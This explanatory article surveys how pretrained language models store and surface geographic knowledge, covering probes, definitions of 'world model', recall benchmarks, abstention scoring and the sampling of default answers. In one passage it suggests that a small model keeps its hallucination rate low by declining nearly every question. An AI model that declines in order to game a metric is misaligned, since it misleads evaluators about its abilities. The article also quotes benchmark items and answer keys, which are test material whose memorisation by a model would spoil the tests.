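# What pretrained models represent about the world, and how to measure it beyond factual recall

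## What it means for a model to represent the world

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a large body of text, images or video to predict its next or missing parts. Information about the world helps a network predict text about the world, so training leaves traces of capitals, borders, dates and distances in the network's adjustable numbers. Researchers usually test for these traces with factual questions, such as what the capital of Chad is. A correct answer is some evidence of them, but it doesn't show how often the model mentions Chad unprompted, whether the network holds anything like Chad's position on a map, or whether the model's various statements about Chad agree with each other. Geography suits these tests because anyone can look up a country's location and population.

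### From a prompt to a probability

Given the prompt "The capital of Chad is", a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a further step transforms the result. This is how the vector at "is" can take up information from "capital" and "Chad". The intermediate vectors are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model maps the last token's final vector to a probability for every token in its vocabulary (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). It samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

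*Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (2023) gives the formula for that last step. If h is the final vector, e(w) the output vector that the model stores for token w, and τ the temperature, then

p(w) = exp(e(w)·h / τ) / Σ exp(e(v)·h / τ), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

The product e(w)·h is a score for how well the token w fits. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and "N'Djamena" scores 4, "Abuja" 2 and "Paris" 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At temperature 2 they flatten to 63%, 23% and 14%, and at 0.5 "N'Djamena" takes 98%. The ranking stays the same, but the two lower-scoring tokens appear far more often at higher temperatures, so a count of a model's outputs is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

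A base model has only been pretrained. It continues text, so after a question it may write an answer or five more questions, as on a quiz page. A chat model is the same network after further training to follow instructions and converse, often with a reward that developers derive from human judgments. That training changes the probabilities the network assigns to possible continuations, so a base model and its chat version can favour different countries even where both hold the same information about them.

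### Four questions about Chad

"What does the model know about Chad?" combines at least four questions. Recall, the most familiar, is whether the model answers "N'Djamena" when asked for the capital. Allocation is how often the model brings up Chad when the user hasn't mentioned it, for example when asked to name any country or write a story set somewhere in Africa. Recoverability is whether a researcher can compute Chad's latitude and longitude from the model's activations, usually with a probe, a small predictor trained for that purpose. Consistency is whether everything the model outputs about Chad and its neighbours could be true of a single map.

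One model can do well on some of these and badly on others. *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* includes a sample continuation of a Wikipedia sentence about Chad that names the capital correctly but puts Sudan to Chad's north and, a few sentences later, to its west. Sudan is actually to the east. The sample also lists the Republic of Chad as Chad's own western neighbour. Another continuation of the same sentence gives the country a population of about 8 million, with more than 50 million of them working in industry and agriculture. These samples illustrate a kind of failure but don't show how common it is now, because models have improved enormously since 2023. Conversely, a model could place Chad and all its neighbours ten degrees too far south and still be right about which countries border each other.

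A model can also recall facts about a topic well but almost never mention it unless asked about it. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, when asked to name a country, answers mostly Japan or mostly Canada, depending on where the word "please" appears in the request.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measured the gap between what a model recalls and what can be recovered from its activations. For each question, it paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. It computed this share first with scores from the model's output probabilities, then with scores from a linear classifier that reads the activations. Across three open-weight models and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, the share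 was higher with the classifier, by 40% on average in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, which the model does not have access to when it generates an answer. The result therefore shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not whether the model could use it.

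Even recall of facts about a single country varies with the language of the question. *NaijaFacts* (2026) compares models' accuracy on questions about Nigeria, the United States and the United Kingdom. In English, accuracy averaged over models is about 50% for the two Western countries and 30 points lower for Nigeria. In Yorùbá, a language of Nigeria, it drops to about 27% for the Western countries and 11.2% for Nigeria. The gap narrows to 16 points because accuracy falls more for the Western countries than for Nigeria.

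### Meaning and coverage

Janowicz and colleagues separate two senses of the word "representation". The first concerns how meaning is constructed. What people count as poverty, or as a forest, depends on their experience, culture, politics and purposes at the time. A botanist and a tax official, for instance, may disagree about whether the wooded savanna of southern Chad is forest. A model that writes about forests has to use some version of the concept, so its output will fit some people's understanding better than others'. The second sense is allocation, the uneven coverage or visibility of places. If the training data describe some regions in much more detail than others, a model may mention those regions too often and answer less accurately about the rest.

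Allocation is much easier to measure than constructed meaning, because researchers can compare it with figures such as population or land area. No similar reference exists for the correct concept of "forest". Tests of consistency and of the concepts inside a network give some evidence about constructed meaning, but a researcher still has to decide whose concept to compare the model's with.

Correctness alone is not enough because many requests have no wrong answer. A model that always answered "Japan" would score 100% on "name a country", so an accuracy test would not detect the skew. Janowicz and colleagues note that people already use such systems to choose holidays, careers, homes and insurance. Ten travellers who ask the same model for a destination may all get the same suggestion, whereas one who asked ten friends could expect a range. Because the outputs are so similar, even a slight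 bias could have large effects at scale, and later models may train on text that carries it. This last part of the argument is a reasonable conjecture, but the chapter's experiments are small and exploratory, and they document lopsided outputs without tracing any effect on where people travel or live.

Janowicz and colleagues also argue that models can recite knowledge they fail to apply. In many countries, city sizes roughly follow a rank-size rule, under which the second-largest city has about half the population of the largest, the third about a third, and so on. Gemini, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all explain the rule when asked. Janowicz and colleagues then asked five models, five times each, to invent an island nation of 60 million people and list its 30 largest cities. Two of the 25 lists, both from GPT-5, cited the rule and came close to following it. None kept the cities' combined population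 within 60 million, and many exceeded it before the tenth city. These impossible totals are stronger evidence of the failure than the odd distributions, which prove little by themselves because, as the chapter concedes, real countries often depart from the rule.

All of this evidence deliberately comes from outputs. Janowicz and colleagues compare studying outputs to cognitive science, which studies the mind through behaviour, and studying a network's internals to neuroscience, which studies the workings of the brain. Methods that examine internals need full access to the network, which the companies behind the most widely used systems do not give, and they cannot show how a deployed system affects people and places. The two approaches work best together. Output studies cannot distinguish information that a model lacks from information that it holds but never states. They also measure the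 whole deployed system, including any tools it uses. A 2025 system asked about overlapping regions may write a short program and run a geometry library, in which case its correct answer is not evidence about the geography in the pretrained model.

### What counts as a world model

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a network contains a "world model", but they mean different things by it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the term for a compressed model of how the states of the physical world change, able to handle every perceptual modality, which excludes text-only language models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses "language world model" for a text generator that predicts what a software agent will observe after its next action. This definition applies to the whole network, regardless of what happens inside it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to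 Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) look for something inside the network that represents the state of the world, and leave aside the effects of actions. Their definition is the relevant one for maps and probes.

The definition begins with a world W, which the network meets only through data. An observation function α turns a state of the world w into input. The network's earlier layers, f₁, turn the input into activations, and its later layers, f₂, turn the activations into output. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

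φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

holds to a good approximation. Here φ reduces the world to a simplified state and g reads the same state from the activations. In the paper's example of a robot vacuum cleaner, w is the living room, α is the camera, φ(w) is the robot's position on a floor plan, and g recovers that position from inside the control network. In the case of Chad, φ would take a place to its latitude and longitude, and g would be a linear probe. Both functions must be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could do the work of building the floor plan itself, and finding it would then reveal little about the network.

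Some trivial cases still pass, so Li and colleagues add further terms.

| Term | What it requires | For an internal map of places |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function reads the state directly from the input data | Word statistics do not already yield the coordinates |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads the state from the output | The training task is something other than giving coordinates |
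| Causal | The state predicts some varying aspect of the output | Moving Chad on the map changes, say, which neighbours the model names |
| Causally complete | The state determines the whole output | Unlikely in any general-purpose language model |
| Local | The relation holds for only some states of the world | The map may work for questions about travel and nowhere else |

Their example of a causal world model is a neuron in a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed its value at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive ones. The neuron is far from causally complete, because a reviewer's mood does not determine which letter comes next.

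These criteria don't include accuracy. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. A world model also doesn't have to explain everything a network does. For example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the board internally but still relies on brittle shortcuts.

A readable map of the world can fail the criteria in more than one way, one of which is that the model may not have learned it. Words for places in the same region appear alongside similar words in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives that when a continuous variable drives which words occur together, a linear function can recover that variable from word vectors fitted to those co-occurrences. In *World Properties without World Models*,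 Barenholtz (2026) tested how far this goes by replacing a language model's activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers and don't process a prompt. Linear probes on these vectors accounted for 50–59% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world. The figure rose to 79% when the probes used vectors for identified Wikipedia entries instead of vectors for the words in each name, compared with about 90% for the language model Llama-2-7B.

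Still, the language model's map was much more accurate. Half its predictions fell within about 760 km of the true location, compared with about 2,450 km for the static vectors. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models, and the largest model in the comparison is small by current standards. The comparison is also not quite the test that Li and colleagues describe, because the static vectors were themselves trained on a corpus. But it does confirm their reason for not calling the maps that probes have found so far "learned".

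A model may also contain a map that it doesn't use. Li and colleagues imagine activations split into two parts, with a world model in one part and later layers that read only the other. A probe would find the map, but the model's output wouldn't depend on it. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes three claims: that a location can be recovered from a model's activations, that the model itself uses the location to tell places apart, and that it uses spatial relations to work out a route. Each claim needs evidence beyond what is needed for the one before it.

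Evidence that a system uses an internal map does not show whether it would make a new map for a new environment. Wu describes two systems that have the same map of six places and the same route-finding procedure, so no question about that map can distinguish them. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections in a new environment. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using the old one.

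### Attention weights and prominence

Each layer of the model runs many attention computations in parallel, called heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of one among that token and those before it, and mixes in their information in those proportions. These weights describe a single computation on a single prompt, so they are too narrow to measure allocation, or what matters to the model overall, despite what the name "attention" suggests. For example, a country that the prompt doesn't mention has no token and so gets no weight, even if the model would readily name it in its continuation.

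A token can also receive heavy attention for reasons unrelated to its content. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to a marker that opens the text and has no meaning of its own. They explain that attention repeated over many layers would make the tokens' vectors too similar, so a head with nothing to contribute puts its weight where it has little effect. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker, which contributes so little that the head changes almost nothing. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models without such a marker, the weight gathered on whichever token came first. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports the same effect in language models without an opening marker. In such a model, "Chad" could receive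 strong attention only because it is the first word of the prompt.

An older dispute concerns whether attention weights at least identify the words behind a particular prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and judged them a noisy guide to what mattered. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), a reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" objected that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the case against attention remained unproven. The dispute is about the influence of words already in the prompt. Even if attention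 weights did identify the influential words, a researcher who wanted to know how prominent Chad is in a model would still have to count how often Chad appears across many outputs, or how many of the model's internal features respond to it.

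## Measuring factual recall, and what the score leaves out

To test factual recall, a researcher chooses a set of facts, turns each one into a question and scores the model's answers. The choices made at each step can change the score by tens of points, even when the model stays the same. Most of these choices came up in an early test from 2019.

### Filling in the blank

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built a test called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). They took facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Most came from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. For each relation they wrote one sentence template by hand, then filled in the subject and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". The model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank, and a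 fact counted as known if the right word came first.

The best model tested was BERT-large, a 2018 network trained to fill in missing words. On the main set of facts, which covered 41 relations, it got 32.3% right. It reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, but only 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects. Some of those errors are faults in the answer key. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the key lists Uganda and BERT's top prediction was India, although Kenya has relations with both.

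Petroni and colleagues argue that such a score is a lower bound on what the model knows, because a different wording can bring out an answer that their wording missed. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) reports that other researchers later raised the best LAMA score to 48.6% by learning the prompts from examples instead of writing them by hand, which supports this argument.

But a model can also score too high by guessing, so 48.6% is not a lower bound on its knowledge. Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject and always ranks the most frequent objects for a relation first. It got 22% on the same facts, only about ten points below BERT-large. Learned prompts add another problem, because the examples used to train them reveal which answers are common. Kalo and Fichtel cite a result in which a network that started with random weights, and so had no factual knowledge,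 reached 21% after training on those examples.

The choice of facts affected scores even more. LAMA accepts only single-token answers, so its geographic answers are mostly countries and large, well-known cities. Kalo and Fichtel drew facts at random from 234 relations, allowed longer answers such as village names, and accepted alternative names and multiple correct answers. The language models of 2022 reached 52.9% on LAMA but 17.6% on their test.

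### Short-answer tests

Current models can answer ordinary questions, so newer tests ask those instead of having the model fill in blanks. Each question still has one short answer, and the model has to answer without a search tool. *SimpleQA*, which OpenAI released with *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 questions. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% when it came out.

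Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the original SimpleQA set was badly unbalanced. For example, 119 of its questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. To make *SimpleQA Verified*, they removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and types of answer, and checked the answer key against other sources. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, which removed 30% of those remaining at that stage. The final set has 1,000 questions.

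One of the remaining questions asks for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The answer key accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees, a band less than five kilometres wide. A model that places Lilongwe ten kilometres too far east scores zero, the same as a model that places it in Peru.

Small edits to the test changed the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time. The main measure is F1, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted. Gemini's F1 rose from 56.5 to 58.4 when Haas and colleagues replaced exact numbers in the answer key with acceptable ranges, then fell to 55.6 when they removed the easiest questions.

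That last step makes the score hard to interpret as an amount of knowledge. At several stages, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly. This leaves more room to measure progress, but a score of 55.6 then doesn't show that Gemini knows 55.6% of the facts in any natural category. The same is true of other recent tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a recall test whose questions reflect the interests of many users and have answers that Wikipedia supports, but it keeps only the questions that models found difficult. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to write 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and they also filtered the questions against leading models.

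Scores on these tests have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified went from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. On AA-Omniscience, the highest accuracy at launch in November 2025 was 39%. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the leaderboard kept by Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, with 67%. The company has since moved to version 1.1 of the test, so some of the increase may come from changes in the questions.

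A score can also rise because of contamination, meaning that the model saw the test's questions and answers in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test itself, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* results page that it suspects contamination in one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

Recalling several facts at once is still much harder. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) contains 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as all the songs by one artist that were nominated for a certain award. A program pairs each item in the model's list with the closest item in the correct list, and another language model judges whether the two match. The score penalises missing and invented items. Among models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 36.5%.

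A low score on such a test could mean that the model doesn't know the facts or that it can't arrange them into the required list. To find out which, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Scores rose by 34 to 65 points (Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6% to 84.7%), so most of the difficulty was recall.

The same experiments show that recall scores depend on more than pretraining. The base version of one mid-sized model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, scored 8.6%, the chat version 13.4%, and the chat version with reasoning switched on 18.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the base model needed five worked examples in its prompt to produce lists at all. Still, instruction training probably made facts from pretraining easier to produce, since it is unlikely to have taught the model so many facts about sports results and film awards.

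In most of these tests, another language model decides which answers are right. Haas and colleagues looked for answers that the grader marked inconsistently. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, but one model multiplied three stars a minute by sixty and answered 180. The grader sometimes accepted this answer and sometimes rejected it. The revised test gives an explicit range for such numbers, while AA-Omniscience has a separate grade for answers that are right but not precise enough.

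### When a model declines to answer

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 20. Model B answers every question and gets 65 right and 35 wrong. Model B has better recall if the measure is the share of all questions answered correctly (65% against 60%), but Model A does if the measure is the share of attempted questions answered correctly (75% against 65%).

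| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 65% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 75% | 65% |
| F1, used in SimpleQA Verified | harmonic mean of the two rows above | 66.7 | 65 |
| Omniscience Index, used in AA-Omniscience | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 40 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 50% | 100% |

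B has the higher plain accuracy, but A does better on every other measure in the table. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, A scores 60 − 20c and B scores 65 − 35c. The scores are equal when c is one third. B is better for a pub quiz where wrong guesses aren't penalised, and A is better for questions about the dose of a medicine.

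Jackson and colleagues set c at 1, so that a wrong answer cancels a right one, and tell models to answer only if they are confident. At launch, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which puts its index at about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and came first on the index with 4.8. The two rankings still differed in Artificial Analysis's results from April 2026, where GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57% but came third on the index with 20. By September the best index had risen to 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

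Measures that reward refusals have a weakness too, because a model can score well on them by declining to answer. A program that declined every question would have an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models at launch. The hallucination rate is even easier to lower this way. In September 2026, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Much larger models had higher rates, so its low rate can't be a sign of exceptional knowledge. Presumably the model declines almost every question it can't answer.

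Refusals can hide what a model represents. Model A might have been able to answer some of the 20 questions it refused, and if it had to guess and got more than five right, it would overtake Model B on plain accuracy. For this reason, Epoch AI has told models not to abstain on SimpleQA Verified since 27 August 2026, and it has retired the scores it measured without that instruction. Epoch AI and AA-Omniscience both report "accuracy", but Epoch AI's figure is now closer to what a model can answer when told not to abstain, while AA-Omniscience's is closer to what it answers when it may abstain and mistakes are penalized.

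Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on the streets, places and districts of cities. Adding an option to decline changed the ranking of the models.

### Recall by region

In several tests, models recalled less about some parts of the world than others. The earlier comparison of Nigeria with the United States and the United Kingdom showed a 30-point gap in English. In ListQA, models across families and sizes scored highest on questions about South America, North America and Europe, and lowest on questions about Africa and Asia.

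The total score on ListQA largely hides this pattern, because 78% of the questions concern North America. A hypothetical model that scores 40% on the North America questions and 20% on the rest would score 35.6% overall. If its score on the rest fell to 10%, its overall score would drop by only 2.2 points.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys why models recall rare facts poorly. A fact's expected effect on the network's weights during training is proportional to how often the fact appears, so a fact in a handful of documents has a small effect that later training can overwrite. Tokenisers also tend to split uncommon names into many fragments, which makes the names harder to learn.

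Other causes arise only after pretraining. Training for helpfulness and safety can teach a model to decline obscure questions, and common sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, which may include the right answer to a rare question. If these causes have a large effect, a regional gap in the answers overstates the gap in what the network has stored.

Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern in *Around the World in 24 Hours*. They gave eight open chat models the date and time in one city and asked for the time in another. The questions covered 289 cities in 217 countries. Llama3-70B, the most accurate of the eight, did best when the second city was in Africa. It also did well for cities in South America and around Russia, but much worse for those in North America and Oceania. Neither income nor population explained the differences.

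The design of the questions probably explains much of this. Most African countries have a single time zone and never change their clocks, while most of the United States and Canada changes them twice a year, so a model has more ways to be wrong about Chicago than about N'Djamena. Holtermann and colleagues examined 200 of Llama3-70B's errors on a harder version of the task, and in 25% of them the model had mishandled daylight saving time. They don't break these errors down by region, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it also fits the good results around Russia, which no longer changes its clocks.

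The choice of cities may also have helped. They come from a time zone database, which has a separate entry wherever clock rules differ or once differed. Its African entries are mostly capitals and other major cities, while its North American entries include places as small as Atikokan in Canada. The lack of any clear pattern by population counts against this explanation, though a city's population is not a direct measure of its fame.

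Holtermann and colleagues did find an effect of familiarity. They measured each model's perplexity on the sentence "I live in" followed by the city and country. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Llama3-70B answered 54% of the questions correctly when both names had low perplexity, and 30% when both had very high perplexity. Perplexity is only a rough stand-in for how often a name occurs in the training data, which they could not inspect. But the result suggests that accuracy depends on familiarity, and on the continent only so far as it predicts familiarity.

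The time questions also require more than recall. When asked directly, Llama3-70B gave the right time zone for 90% of the cities. But it got 56% right when it had to convert the time from one city to another, and 33% when it also had to add some hours. When the prompt supplied the time zones, accuracy on the last task rose to 76%. Much of the failure therefore came from difficulty using facts that the model could usually state when asked. ListQA depends far more on how many obscure details a model has retained, so scores there should drop most for regions with less text about them.

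ListQA's ranking of regions is not definitive. Its question writers picked Wikipedia tables about popular subjects and did not match the African questions to the North American ones in topic or difficulty. Every model scores much higher on some topics, such as travel, than on others, so if the questions about Africa are more often on harder topics, that accounts for some of the gap. The amount of English text about South America does not easily explain its high scores, which come from a small sample.

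A fairer comparison would ask the same kinds of questions about every place. Wang and colleagues come closer by using the same 21 tasks for each city. Models made fewer errors about New York than about Beijing or London. The Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen models, scored higher on Beijing than on London, while the American GPT-4o mini and larger Llama models did better on London, some slightly and some clearly.

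However, their scores call for caution. Random guessing would score about 36% on Beijing, and the best model reached only 50%. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 42.9%, almost level with GPT-4o at 43.7%, which suggests that the scores reflect multiple-choice habits as well as knowledge of Beijing.

Identical templates don't guarantee equal difficulty. A question that involves daylight saving has the same wording for every city, but it is easier for N'Djamena, which doesn't change its clocks. To compare regions, a researcher needs to report results separately for each type of question and check how accurate a simple guess would be in each region.

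### What a correct answer establishes

Recall tests are the most direct way to check whether a model's statements are true. If a model without search tools correctly answers a question that is hard to guess, it must have learned the answer from its training data and been able to produce it in response to that wording.

The score doesn't measure how often the model brings up a fact unprompted, or how it organises the facts it has. Someone who has memorised a list of capitals and a list of borders can pass a test on both without having a map that connects them, but would struggle with a place on neither list.

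The score also leaves out whatever the questions don't cover, including any false beliefs the model holds. A list of 1,000 or 6,000 questions is a tiny sample of what a large model can state, and the question writers chose subjects that they or their users cared about. Two lines of research try to get beyond these limits. One looks for knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's first answer, and the other works without a list of questions.

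### Knowledge below the first answer

Even in LAMA, when a model's first answer was wrong, it often ranked the right word close behind. BERT-large ranked the right word in its top ten for about 60% of the facts and in its top hundred for about 80%. A score that counts only first answers treats a model that ranked "Florence" second the same as one that ranked it ten-thousandth.

The measure of knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues, described above, takes the whole ranking into account. If A is the set of correct answers to a question, W the set of plausible wrong ones and S the scoring method, the measure is

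K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(w)) / (|A| × |W|),

where a is an answer from A and w an answer from W. Scores assigned at random would give a K of about 50%. The model has hidden knowledge if K is higher with scores from the classifier that reads its activations than with its own output probabilities.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Chad, and the candidates are one correct answer and nine wrong ones. If the output probabilities rank "Abuja" first and "N'Djamena" second, the correct answer ranks above eight of the nine wrong ones, so K is 8/9, or 89%. An ordinary recall test would give the model zero. If the classifier ranks "N'Djamena" first, its K is 100%, and the 11-point difference is hidden knowledge. The 89% isn't hidden, because anyone who can see the output probabilities can find it, and the same is true of BERT's near misses.

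Gekhman and colleagues found an average gap of 40% in addition to such near misses, so a recall test can understate what a network holds even after allowing for them. But their method needs plausible wrong answers for every question, and it improves the scoring of a fixed set of questions without adding any.

### Extracting beliefs without a list

GPTKB, a project that Hu and colleagues began in 2024, uses the model's answers to choose the next questions. It first prompts the model for facts about one subject, in the same subject, relation, object form as LAMA's. A program then picks out the names among the objects and prompts the model about each of them, repeating the process with the names in the new answers. From one starting subject, GPT-4o mini produced about 105 million statements on 2.9 million subjects.

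A 2025 version applied the same process to GPT-4.1 and collected about 100 million statements. *Mining the Mind* (Ghosh et al., 2025) found that the accuracy of this collection was well below what earlier benchmarks had suggested, that many statements were inconsistent, and that the knowledge in it differed considerably from that in existing databases. These results may be compatible with the benchmarks, because an open request for facts encourages the model to keep writing after it has run out of facts it can recall, while a benchmark question is about one fact that is known to exist.

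The method brings up facts that no question writer would have thought of, and it can reveal unexpected errors. It has no answer key, though, so checking even a sample means searching for each statement elsewhere. A true statement about an obscure village may have no other source online. One error can also lead to others. If the model invents a town in southern Chad, the program will ask about the town, and the model may then invent a population, a mayor and a neighbouring town.

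## Measuring what a model brings up by default

A program that extracts a model's beliefs still has to name a subject in each prompt. A prompt about a town in southern Chad shows what the model generates about the town, but not how likely the model was to mention it unprompted. To measure that, a researcher repeats a request with many acceptable answers many times and counts how often each answer appears. The most frequent answer is the model's default for that category.

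Models have defaults for numbers as well as places. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) cites a finding that popular models asked to guess a number between 1 and 50 pick 27 disproportionately often.

### Sampling and counting

The prompt should name the category without favouring any member, for example "Name a country". The researcher also writes several paraphrases, because a result for one wording may not hold for another. Each run should start with no earlier messages. If the model's previous answer, "Japan", is still in the context when the question is repeated, the model will probably choose something else, so its answers would look more varied than those that separate users receive.

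The researcher repeats the runs at several temperatures, extracts the country names, merges variants such as "Holland" and "the Netherlands", and counts them. The researcher also has to decide, for example, whether to count both countries when an answer includes two.

The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. A few dozen are enough to spot a strong default. It takes more to show erasure, where the model names a country far less often than its share of a reference such as population would suggest. A country that the model names 0.5% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200 runs, so its absence would not show erasure.

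With an open-weight model, a researcher can instead read the probability of each country's name directly from the output. This removes the sampling error but misses answers that begin with other words, such as "Sure! How about Japan?"

### Japan, Canada and the position of "please"

Janowicz and colleagues followed this procedure in the GPT-5.1 test mentioned earlier, sending each of two prompts 200 times at temperature 0.3. "Name a country, please." produced Japan 168 times, and "Please name a country." produced Canada 104 times. A third country, Brazil, appeared only when they raised the temperature to 1.0, so the table assumes that the other 32 answers to the first prompt were Canada and the other 96 answers to the second were Japan.

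| | "Name a country, please." | "Please name a country." |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 168 (84%) | 96 (48%) |
| Canada | 32 (16%) | 104 (52%) |
| 95% margin of error on each share | ±5 points | ±7 points |
| Entropy | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Effective number of countries | 1.55 | 2.00 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next answer is. If p is the share of each country, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

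A model that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of 0 bits, and one that split its answers evenly between two countries would have 1 bit. For the prompt with "please" at the end, the entropy is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 2.64 = 0.63 bits.

Entropy in bits is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it into an effective number, 2 to the power of H, which is the number of equally frequent countries that would give the same entropy. The effective number for the same prompt is 1.55, so the model's answers are less varied than an even split between two countries.

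Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation*, describe a family of such measures, which they take from ecology, where the same formula counts species in a forest:

D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The number q sets how much rare answers matter. At q = 0, the formula just counts the different countries, so a single stray answer in 200 runs raises the count by one. As q approaches 1, the formula gives the effective number in the table. At q = 2, frequent answers dominate. The answers to "Name a country, please." score 2, 1.55 and 1.37 on these three settings, so a reported "diversity" is hard to interpret without the value of q.

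None of these measures accounts for how similar the answers are. A model that splits its answers evenly between Belgium and the Netherlands scores the same as one that splits them evenly between Belgium and Chad. Liu and his co-authors therefore also use a version that discounts similar answers. If a researcher sets the similarity of Belgium and the Netherlands at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then at q = 2 an even split between them counts as 1.33 countries instead of 2. The result then depends on how the researcher defines similarity, and no definition is neutral.

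Janowicz and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as favouring Canada when "please" comes first, but a result of 104 to 96 could easily arise by chance from an even split. The evidence that the wording changes the distribution is much stronger. Japan's share differs by 36 points between the two prompts, with a 95% interval of about 27 to 45 points.

This 36-point difference is also the distance between the two distributions, meaning the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one into the other. A paraphrase check needs to measure this distance as well as entropy, because different distributions can have the same entropy. If one wording gave 84% Japan and 16% Canada and another gave the reverse, the entropies would be identical, but the distance would be 68 points.

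The low temperature probably makes the effect look larger than it would be for most users, because at low temperatures a small change in the scores can produce a large change in the counts. By the earlier temperature formula, the gap between two tokens' scores is the temperature multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With "please" at the end, Japan leads Canada by 0.3 × ln(84/16), or about 0.5. With "please" at the start, Canada leads by about 0.02. At temperature 1, the same scores would give Japan about 62% of the answers to one prompt and 49% to the other, a difference of 13 points instead of 36. This calculation assumes that the model chooses the country with a single token, and it ignores any third country.

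Defaults also differ between models from the same company. At temperature 0.7, GPT-4.1 answered "Brazil" to "Name a country, please." in 190 of 200 runs. GPT-5 mostly answered "Japan" and gave "Brazil" four times.

### The strength of a default

Janowicz and colleagues propose to measure how strongly a model holds on to a default by how far a researcher has to raise the temperature before another answer appears. For a category C with the default c*,

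ds(C) ∝ min{T > 0 | there is an i ≠ c* with p(i) > δ}.

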